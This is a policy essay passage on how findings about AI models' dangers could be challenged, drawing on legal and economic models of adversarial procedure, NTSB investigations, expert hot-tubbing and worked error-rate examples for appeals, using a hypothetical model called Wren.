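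*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes a panel that had this problem. The FDA asked three scientists to judge the safety of the sweetener aspartame, with other scientists as witnesses and no questioning by lawyers. The panel was fairly good at exposing disagreements. It concluded that aspartame needed more testing to see whether it caused brain tumors, but the FDA approved some uses anyway. Even if the panel and the FDA had agreed about every experiment, they could still have disagreed about whether to wait for more testing before approving aspartame.

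Jasanoff thinks agencies do better when scientists and officials negotiate. In one of her cases, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won its advisers' support for a disputed method of assessing the risks of ozone after it stopped insisting that they discuss only science. But the EPA had also improved its analysis by then. Officials and experts can also agree on a finding that is wrong, so her evidence is stronger on what makes a finding acceptable than on what makes it accurate.

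### When rivals bring out the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a decision-maker can learn the truth from parties who want a particular answer. In their model, a party can hide facts but can't lie, as if it could only hand over authentic records.

Suppose Alder has a record of how many of 40 practice networks Wren can enter, and wants the agency to think the number is low. If Alder says nothing, a skeptical agency assumes the worst, 40, so Alder gains by proving any lower number. If Alder proves only that the number is "30 or fewer", the agency assumes 30, so Alder has a reason to be more exact if the true number is 23. The agency learns the true number this way without an opponent to challenge Alder, but only if it knows that Alder has the record and which way Alder wants to mislead it.

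A less careful agency might hear "30 or fewer" and guess 15. But if a rival has the same record and wants Wren off the market, the rival will disprove any guess that is too low, and Alder will disprove any that is too high. The agency reaches 23 without being skeptical, because every wrong guess gives one side a reason to correct it.

This is a good argument for adversarial procedure, but it depends on strong assumptions: both sides have the record, neither can fake it, and for every possible mistake, at least one side prefers the truth.

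### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked who would make the effort to find it. A simplified version of their model follows, with Wren as the example.

The agency can withdraw Wren (decision A), allow general release (decision B), or keep the default of selling it only to vetted security firms. Two facts matter:

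- θ_A is −1 if Wren gives attackers a serious new ability, and 0 if it doesn't.
- θ_B is 1 if the safeguards would hold up in general use, and 0 if they wouldn't.

The agency should choose A if the sum θ = θ_A + θ_B is −1, B if it is 1, and the default if it is 0. Each fact differs from 0 with probability α. Searching for proof of one fact costs K and finds the proof, if it exists, with probability q, so a search succeeds with probability x = αq. In this example, K is $21,000, and with α = 0.5 and q = 0.6, x is 0.3.

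The crucial assumption is that the agency can base rewards only on the final decision, perhaps because it can't write a contract that specifies good evidence in advance. It could pay a neutral investigator a bonus whenever the evidence justifies leaving the default. Searching for one fact gives the investigator a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching for both raises this only to 2x(1 − x), or 42%, because the agency keeps the default and pays nothing if the investigator finds proof of both a serious danger and good safeguards.

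Now suppose the agency hires one advocate for A and another for B, and pays each only if their side wins. An advocate who searches has a chance of x(1 − x), or 21%, of earning the bonus, while one who doesn't search has no chance.

| | One neutral investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What the deciding search adds to the chance of a bonus | 12 points | 21 points each |
| Smallest bonus that gets both searches done | $175,000 | $100,000 each |
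| Average total payment | $73,500 | $42,000 |
| Cost of the two searches | $42,000 | $42,000 |

With a bonus of $150,000, the neutral investigator would stop after one search, but each advocate would still search. If x were 0.5 or more, no bonus of this kind would get the investigator to search for both facts. The investigator also has a reason to hide evidence, because in the 9% of cases where both proofs turn up, concealing one would earn the bonus. Advocates hide unfavorable evidence too, but their opponents are looking for it.

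The advantage disappears if the agency can pay an investigator for the evidence found. A neutral investigator paid $70,000 for each proof would do both searches for the same average cost as the advocates. Many public investigators also work hard for a salary because they care about the job or their reputation. Still, *Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper that lets pay depend on the information provided, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. That finding makes sense for Alder, which needs no bonus to look for evidence in Wren's favor.

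### What fails when the sides are unequal

The hospital worried about Wren can't afford much of a search for evidence. If Alder looks for evidence that the safeguards work and nobody looks for evidence of danger, the chance that the agency allows general release of a model that gives attackers a serious new ability rises from 6% to 15% in the example. This happens even though Alder hasn't lied or hidden anything, because the agency hears evidence from only one side.

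Money can distort findings more when tests are noisy, because a developer can pay for repeated tests and show the agency only the passes. If an unsafe filter has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. An opponent who could see all 20 results would point out the failures. Wagner (2005) argues for similar reasons against letting interested parties decide the quality of scientific studies through adversarial attacks.

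The problem is worse when Alder also holds all the evidence. The rival in Milgrom and Roberts' model then has nothing to reveal, so the agency has to assume that any gap in Alder's records hides unfavorable evidence. That works if Alder could have filled the gap, but current tests can't rule out some dangerous capabilities, so even an honest developer may be unable to prove they are absent. The agency should assume the worst when a test log is missing, but not when nobody knows how to run the test.

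A procedure can reduce both problems by paying for the weaker side's experts and making the developer disclose every test, including unfavorable ones. In Hyun Song Shin's (1998) model, adversarial procedure can outperform an equally well-informed neutral investigator, but partly because the judge puts the burden of proof on the side that is likely to know more.

### What the experiments found

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on adversarial procedure with colleagues at the University of North Carolina in the 1970s. They tested several separate claims.

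Their 1972 study tested whether hearing from two opposing sides reduces bias. Students first read about other cases, which led some of them to expect the defendant to be guilty. They then judged an assault case with evenly balanced evidence, presented either by one person or by two opponents who each presented a side. The expectation influenced those students less when they heard two opposing presentations. But everyone got the same facts, so the study did not test how well either procedure finds evidence.

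In a 1973 study of how people search for evidence, law students acted as investigators and could buy facts about a case one at a time. Some represented a client and others worked for the court. When the early facts went against their client, the students with clients searched harder than the neutral ones, which fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction. But when most of the evidence favored one side, the judge got a picture that was more balanced than reality. In a case about Wren, extra effort by a losing developer could make a clear danger look like an open question.

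In a 1974 study, students played rival companies in a business game, and the experimenters accused one side of spying on the other. A mock trial followed, with procedures that varied by group. Participants rated the adversarial trial as fairer and were more satisfied with its verdict, whether they won or lost. A 1978 study in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany also found that students preferred adversarial procedure, even in the countries whose courts are more inquisitorial. In Justin Sevier's *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (2014), however, participants thought the adversarial approach was better at producing justice but the inquisitorial one was better at finding the truth.

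Thibaut and Walker thought adversarial control suited conflicts of interest, where the aim is a fair result. For purely scientific questions, where the aim is truth, they thought a neutral decision-maker should control the process instead. They wanted the decision-maker for scientific and technical claims to be "a scientist (or panel of scientists)" (quoted in Jurs).

Michael Block and colleagues tested more directly how well each procedure uncovers facts in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Volunteers played the two parties and the judge in a mock dispute in which one party knew a damaging fact. The parties questioned each other in the adversarial version, and the judge asked the questions in the inquisitorial version. The adversarial version revealed the hidden fact more often when the other party had some clue to it, but the inquisitorial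 version revealed it more often when the other party knew nothing.

This is probably the most useful of these results for AI. A rival developer or an experienced tester may know what to ask Alder, but the hospital doesn't, so it would do better with an investigator who can open Alder's files. The experiment was small and artificial, though, and nobody appears to have repeated it with real technical evidence.

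In a later study, Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins had people solve math problems with advice from competing experts, who could lie. Competition alone didn't help the weaker participants much. They did much better when experts faced a penalty for lying or a chance of being checked. Milgrom and Roberts' result also depends on this kind of safeguard against lying.

Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' risk, misleading some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defense. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores. The gap was larger on a scale that relied heavily on judgment than on one with more mechanical scoring. Two honest experts on Wren could also disagree because different sides hired them, especially if the standard is "a strong argument" rather than a count of networks.

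### Air accidents: an investigation with the manufacturer inside

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses an inquisitorial procedure in a field where companies hold much of the evidence. When an airliner crashes, the board's staff lead the investigation and invite the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and others with relevant knowledge to join as "parties". Each party sends technical people, who work in groups on subjects such as engines or flight controls. The board's rules exclude anyone in a legal position and anyone who represents claimants or insurers.

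The parties help collect and check the facts and can propose their own conclusions, but they don't take part in the board's analysis or vote on the probable cause. The board can also discipline them. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company gave reporters details of the inquiry into a lost door panel.

Under a similar procedure for AI, Alder's engineers could explain Wren's logs and correct the count of break-ins while the investigators controlled the evidence. But the people who know most about a product may also have the most to hide. A RAND study in 2000 warned that the party system could be unreliable when an accident was complex and a lot of money was at stake, and urged the board to use more independent experts. Passengers' families can't be parties, so nobody in the working groups represents the people who were hurt.

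A party or anyone else with a direct interest can ask the board to reconsider its findings. The petition must present new evidence or show that the board made an error, and it can't simply repeat old arguments. There is no deadline, which suits a field where evidence can appear years later.

The board has changed its mind on important questions. In February 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines 747 near Honolulu, and nine passengers died. The board's 1990 report concluded that the door had not been properly latched. Kevin and Susan Campbell, whose son was among the dead, investigated and developed a persuasive theory that an electrical fault was responsible. The US Navy then recovered the door from the floor of the Pacific, which provided the physical evidence needed to settle the matter. In 1992 the board issued a new report that blamed a faulty switch or wiring.

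If the board refuses to reconsider a finding, a court won't decide whether the finding was right. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the father of a pilot who died in a 2006 crash challenged the board's finding that his daughter was at fault. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the finding had no legal consequences for anyone. The board doesn't issue licenses or fines, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

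That is a reasonable trade-off in an investigation where companies can speak fairly freely, but it would be hard to justify for a finding that takes a model off the market. An AI agency could separate the two steps, with an investigative body that reports on what Wren can do and a regulator whose decision to restrict Wren goes to court. But the companies would be more guarded if they knew the regulator would use the report against them.

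### Experts who testify together

Some courts combine the two methods by having opposing experts give evidence together, a practice that Australian courts developed and lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At the hearing, the judge leads them in a discussion of the disputed points, and they can question each other. The lawyers also ask questions, but they don't control the whole exchange.

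The joint statement closely resembles the list that Mazur considered the most useful product of a science court. England added joint testimony to its civil procedure rules in 2013, and a 2016 review by its Civil Justice Council found that judges and many lawyers thought it saved time and made the evidence clearer. There is much less evidence on whether it helps courts reach more accurate decisions. A confident expert can also dominate a more careful one during joint testimony.

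For Wren, Alder's expert and the agency's could review the 23 break-ins together and probably agree on most of them within a day. The judge could then spend the hearing on the remaining disagreements, such as whether practice networks resemble real ones. But the hospital would need its own expert in those discussions, with access to the same records, or the joint statement might record only what Alder and the agency had agreed.

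## The cases compared: who may contest, on what evidence and with what effect

Each row of this table covers the main way to dispute a finding in one of the cases.

| Case | Who may challenge | Before whom | How closely the reviewer looks | Burden of proof | Evidence the challenger sees | Interim effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | Anyone "directly and adversely affected" | The bureau that issued them | As closely as it chooses | In effect, the challenger | Very little, by Anthropic's account | Controls stay | 18 days, ended by negotiation |
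| Pentagon supply-chain finding | The excluded supplier | Two federal courts | Lawfulness and reasons | Supplier | The government's file, after the finding | One court suspended it, one didn't | About 6 and 7 months |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer | Secretary of commerce, then a court | Second look, then reasons only | Secretary at the hearing, developer in court | Everything the secretary relied on | Order stays | Up to 30 days for the hearing |
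| EU AI Act | Provider | European Commission, then EU courts | Manifest errors, but fully for fines | Provider on the compute threshold, Commission on breaches | The file, partly through outside experts (fines only) | Decision stays unless a court suspends it | No public challenge yet |
| Developer's own clearance, under California's SB 53 | Anyone can complain, only the attorney general can enforce | Attorney general, then a state court | Whether the developer followed its framework | Attorney general | What the developer publishes | Model stays on sale | No public action in about 10 months |
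| US reactor license | Mostly neighbors | Board independent of the staff | Closely, on admitted issues | Applicant | The application and the parties' evidence | Some changes take effect first | About 3 years at Seabrook |
| EU drug refusal | Applicant | Same committee, new lead assessor | Closely, on points raised | Applicant | The committee's reasons | Refusal stays | 112 days for lecanemab |
| EU order to test a chemical | Company | Independent Board of Appeal | Closely, on points raised | Company must identify a mistake | The agency's reasons | Appeal suspends the order | About 2 years in BASF's case |
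| European patent | Anyone but the owner | Three examiners, then independent boards | Closely | Mostly the opponent | The public file | Patent stays | 19 months on average, before any appeal |
| Science court | Advocates for each side | Scientists from neighboring fields | Closely, on facts only | Not specified | What each side presents | The sides couldn't agree | Never heard a full case |

The nuclear, chemicals and patent boards have technical knowledge and are independent of whoever made the finding. None of the AI cases has such a board. Instead, a developer's challenge goes to the officials who restricted it or to a judge who mostly checks their reasons. But independent expert review has been slow. In the cases above, the nuclear and chemicals boards took two to three years, while the drug committee reversed its own decision in under four months.

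In almost every case the finding stays in force during the challenge. A restricted model therefore stays off the market and a cleared one stays on it, so any mistake the evaluator made keeps having an effect until somebody corrects it.

### What each challenger knows and wants

Alder knows Wren best and has a strong reason to find the mistakes that hurt it, but it could also appeal just to cause delay or to exhaust a small agency. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act limits the second tactic by letting the secretary summarily refuse a repeat application to lift an order unless it is based mainly on new facts.

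Developers may also appeal too rarely because they need the government's goodwill. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with Fable led to the June controls, and that the experience had damaged trust. Anthropic's side denies that it refused a fix. Whichever account is right, another developer could reasonably conclude that arguing with officials is risky. A lack of appeals therefore wouldn't show that the agency's findings were sound.

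A business customer knows much less about the tests but can show what a restriction costs. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the Pentagon ruling creates uncertainty for contractors, who must choose suppliers without knowing which one the government will exclude next. Customers' interests usually match the developer's, so a developer that lost its appeal could get a friendly customer to bring another. A customer that doubted Wren's safety would probably switch suppliers rather than pay for a case.

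Rivals have the money and skill to challenge a clearance well, and they can test Wren against their own models. But they also profit whenever Wren is off the market. A rival could file its challenge the day before a launch, or use the case to learn Alder's secrets. Amazon, whose report led to the June controls, builds its own models but also has a large stake in Anthropic, so it stood to both gain and lose financially. Rivals sometimes have a reason not to bring a challenge, because a ruling that Wren's filter is too weak could also count against theirs.

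Outside evaluators know how to test a model, though they often lack access. They mostly stand to gain reputation and future work. A researcher who breaks a safeguard gets more attention than one who tries for a month and fails, which encourages exaggeration. An evaluator who hopes for a contract from Alder has an incentive to understate problems instead. Requiring challengers to submit an example that the reviewer can reproduce would prevent much of the exaggeration, but it wouldn't help when evaluators choose to say nothing.

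Alder's employees may know which tests the company left out of its report. They gain little from speaking up and could lose their jobs. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that FRONTIER's July text lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but doesn't protect whistleblowers. An employee with a grievance could make a false or unfair report, but the agency can check it against the company's records. Employees would probably do better as sources than as parties to a case, since few could afford to fight their employer for months.

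The hospital knows little about Wren, but it knows how long its patients could manage without working computers, which matters for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Together, Alder's potential victims have more at stake than Alder does, but each has too little at stake to justify hiring experts. Advocacy groups can bring challenges on their behalf, although some will use a challenge to one model to fight AI development in general. A publicly funded advocate might work better. Most US states have an office that represents consumers in disputes over electricity prices, and it can act without finding a customer who can afford a lawyer.

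Another government may have its own testers and intelligence. It also has a legitimate complaint if a US clearance exposes its citizens to attacks, because they have no vote on it. But it might want to protect a domestic AI company or see secret evidence. Governments can already challenge some foreign safety decisions under trade law. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled for the United States and Canada against a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, because the EU hadn't based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban anyway and accepted retaliatory tariffs. Trade law helps exporters fight restrictions but offers little to a government that thinks another country's clearance is wrong. A right to submit evidence and get a reasoned answer would help such a government without making it a party.

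### What different rights do to the errors

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator assesses 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous models and flags 10% of the safe ones. This gives 18 correct findings of danger, 2 false clearances, 8 false alarms and 72 correct clearances. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong findings brought to it and overturns 10% of the right ones.

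| Who challenges | False alarms | False clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 2 |
| Developers challenge every finding of danger | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 2 + (18 × 0.1) = 3.8 |
| Outsiders also challenge every original clearance | 3.2 + (72 × 0.1) = 10.4 | (2 × 0.4) + 1.8 = 2.6 |
| Same, but a filter admits 80% of challenges to wrong clearances and 10% of challenges to right ones | 3.2 + (72 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 3.9 | 2 − (2 × 0.8 × 0.6) + 1.8 ≈ 2.8 |

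Developers' appeals cut total errors from 10 to 7 but nearly double the false clearances. They remove 4.8 false alarms, but the reviewer also reverses 1.8 of the 18 correct findings of danger it hears, and these become false clearances. If a false clearance does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, the public would be better off with no appeals than with appeals for developers alone.

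Letting outsiders challenge every clearance reduces false clearances, but even a fairly good reviewer would reverse many more correct clearances than false ones, because most of the evaluator's clearances are correct. Of the 8.4 clearances the reviewer would reverse, only 1.2 would be for dangerous models.

The filter removes most of this problem. The reviewer hears 8.8 challenges to clearances instead of 74, and more than half of the models whose clearances it reverses are dangerous. Compared with appeals for developers alone, the filtered system has about one fewer false clearance and 0.7 more false alarms. That is an improvement unless a false alarm is clearly worse than a false clearance.

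However, the filtered system still leaves more dangerous models on the market than having no review. This changes if the reviewer is more careful with findings that are right. Suppose it overturns 5% of them instead of 10%, and everything else stays the same:

| Who challenges | False alarms | False clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Developers, and outsiders without a filter | 6.8 | 1.7 |
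| Developers, and outsiders with the filter | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The filtered system now does better than no review on both kinds of error, so the quality of the reviewer can matter as much as the rules on who may challenge. To get this result, the reviewer needs better evidence or more expertise than the evaluator had, because rerunning the same flawed test will probably repeat the same error. Just becoming more reluctant to reverse findings wouldn't work, since the reviewer would then correct fewer mistakes.

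The filter is the example's most optimistic assumption, because it can recognize good challenges only if outsiders can get enough evidence to show that a clearance is doubtful. If they get so little evidence that the filter admits just 10% of challenges, whether the clearance is right or wrong, they will correct an average of only 0.12 of the two original false clearances.

The example also leaves out any effect on the evaluator. An agency that knows outsiders can dispute its clearances may test more carefully, just as patent applicants seem to become choosier about what they file after losing. That would strengthen the case for outside challenges, but nobody knows how large the effect would be for AI.

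### When a release cannot be undone

Alder can switch Wren off after losing a case if it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes Wren's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and Alder can't get those copies back if the model is later found to be dangerous.

In the first version of the example, developers appeal 26 findings of danger, of which 18 are correct. If an appeal automatically lifted the restriction, 18 dangerous models would go on sale along with 8 safe ones. Restrictions should therefore normally stay in force during an appeal, but a reviewer needs the power to suspend one that is plainly based on a mistake.

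The numbers are very different for clearances. Suspending all 74 as soon as somebody objected would hold back 72 safe models to stop 2 dangerous ones. Suspending only those that passed the filter would hold back 7.2 safe models to stop 1.6 dangerous ones, or 4.5 safe models for each dangerous one. For a model that its developer can switch off, suspension makes sense only if a dangerous model does at least 4.5 times as much harm in a month as a month's delay to a safe one. Some hacking and biology models might meet that test, but most other models probably wouldn't. A reviewer could also choose a partial measure, such as limiting the model to vetted users until the review is decided.

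A review that starts after a model's weights are published can't stop the harm. The sensible time for a challenge is a short, fixed period between clearance and publication, extended if the challenge passes the filter. FRONTIER's July text already contains a possible trigger for this period, because it lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer could first offer the model on its own computers, which would give outsiders a chance to find problems while the developer can still withdraw it.

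Waiting to release an open model's weights delays outside testing. Once researchers can download them, they don't need the developer's permission to test the model, so they can gather evidence that outsiders usually lack. This is a good reason to keep the waiting period short, but the evidence doesn't help much if it shows that the model should have stayed private.

The distinction is also imperfect, because switching Wren off doesn't fix the software flaws it has already helped criminals find, and a thief may have copied the weights. But a model behind a developer's own filter is still much easier to withdraw than one that thousands of people have downloaded.

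A suspension is also more tempting to abuse than an ordinary challenge. US courts usually require a party that wins a temporary injunction to post security, which covers the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. A similar rule would discourage a rival from blocking Wren's launch on weak grounds. It would also end the hospital's case, so the reviewer would need to be able to waive it for challengers with no commercial interest.

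### Evidence that a challenger may not see

Secrecy affects Alder and the hospital differently. The agency can usually show Alder how Wren broke into a network, because Alder could get the same dangerous information from its own model. The agency has better reasons to withhold its unused test tasks, a rival's confidential data or an intelligence report. Almost everything useful to the hospital is secret, including much of what Alder told the agency.

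One solution is to show the evidence to vetted outside experts who work for the challenger but can't tell it what they read. The European Commission will do this in cases about fines, and it can make the experts read sensitive documents on its own premises. In exceptional circumstances it can withhold a document even from them. The experts have a week after getting access to ask the Commission for a version of a document that their client may read. The Commission will agree only if the client's right to be heard depends on it, which is quite hard to show when the client doesn't know what the document contains.

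The other main solution is closed review, in which a judge or independent reviewer reads the secret evidence without the challenger or its experts. Fewer people can leak the evidence, and the hospital doesn't have to pay anyone. But a reviewer who hears from only one side may miss an error that the other side would spot at once. For example, the Pentagon's belief that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely was discredited only after the company's executives could answer it.

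British immigration and terrorism cases combine the two. Since 1997 a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, has been able to challenge secret evidence in a closed hearing on behalf of someone who can't attend. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss it with that person. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this wasn't enough for some detained terrorism suspects, because the government had told them too little for them to give their advocates useful instructions. The government has to disclose at least the substance of the main allegations.

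A similar minimum seems reasonable for AI, although losing the right to sell a model is much less serious than losing one's freedom. The agency could tell Alder that Wren got past a certain type of defense in 23 networks without revealing which networks they were. Alder could then say whether its records fit that account.

Vetted experts are probably the better choice for disputes over test records, where a specialist can find a counting error or an unfair comparison. Closed review is easier to justify when the evidence comes from intelligence sources. If the reviewer can open Alder's files, closed review could also suit the hospital, which may not know what to look for.

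Both methods need people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the result. Such people are scarce, and many have worked for a developer. A strict ban on past ties could leave nobody competent to check Wren's score, so it may be better to have people disclose their ties and exclude only those whose ties are current or very recent. The reviewer should also be able to pay for the hospital's expert, or vetted access will mostly benefit Alder.

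### Appeals that outlast the model

Officials can make a finding much faster than anyone can overturn it. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth's supply-chain finding came a week after his ultimatum. The rulings on it took another six to seven months, which is longer than it took for Fable 5 to have a successor.

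A late ruling can still be useful if it applies to the next model. Whether Wren entered 19 or 23 networks stops mattering to Alder once Wren is obsolete, but a ruling on whether practice networks are good evidence about real ones would also apply to tests of Wren's successor. Reviewers could therefore decide questions of method even after a developer has withdrawn the model.

US courts can sometimes do this. They normally dismiss a case once a ruling would no longer make a practical difference, but they make an exception for short-lived actions that the same party will probably face again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court heard a dispute over government contracts that had already ended, because two years was too short to complete a court challenge. A 90-day order against Wren would easily be short enough, but Alder would still have to show that it could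 reasonably expect another similar order.

FRONTIER's July text might also leave Alder with a restriction to contest after it stopped selling Wren, because an order would normally extend to later models that the developer trains largely on the restricted model's outputs.

Some questions can have much shorter deadlines than others. A reviewer could recount Wren's break-ins within days and compare its abilities with those of existing tools within a week or two. A new attack on the filter might take a couple of months. Deciding these questions separately would let Alder get rid of a restriction that depended on a counting error without waiting for the rest of the case.

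A quick decision is also less risky if the reviewer can reopen it. The European Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly. A power to reopen would be especially valuable for clearances, though developers would need some protection from having cases reopened repeatedly, such as a requirement for new evidence.

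Short deadlines favor whoever already has the evidence, usually the developer. If the hospital has 30 days to challenge a clearance and spends 25 waiting for records, it has five days left to find an expert. The time limit for outsiders should therefore start when they, or a vetted expert working for them, can see the evidence. This would also give a developer that wants a quick answer a good reason to hand over its records promptly.
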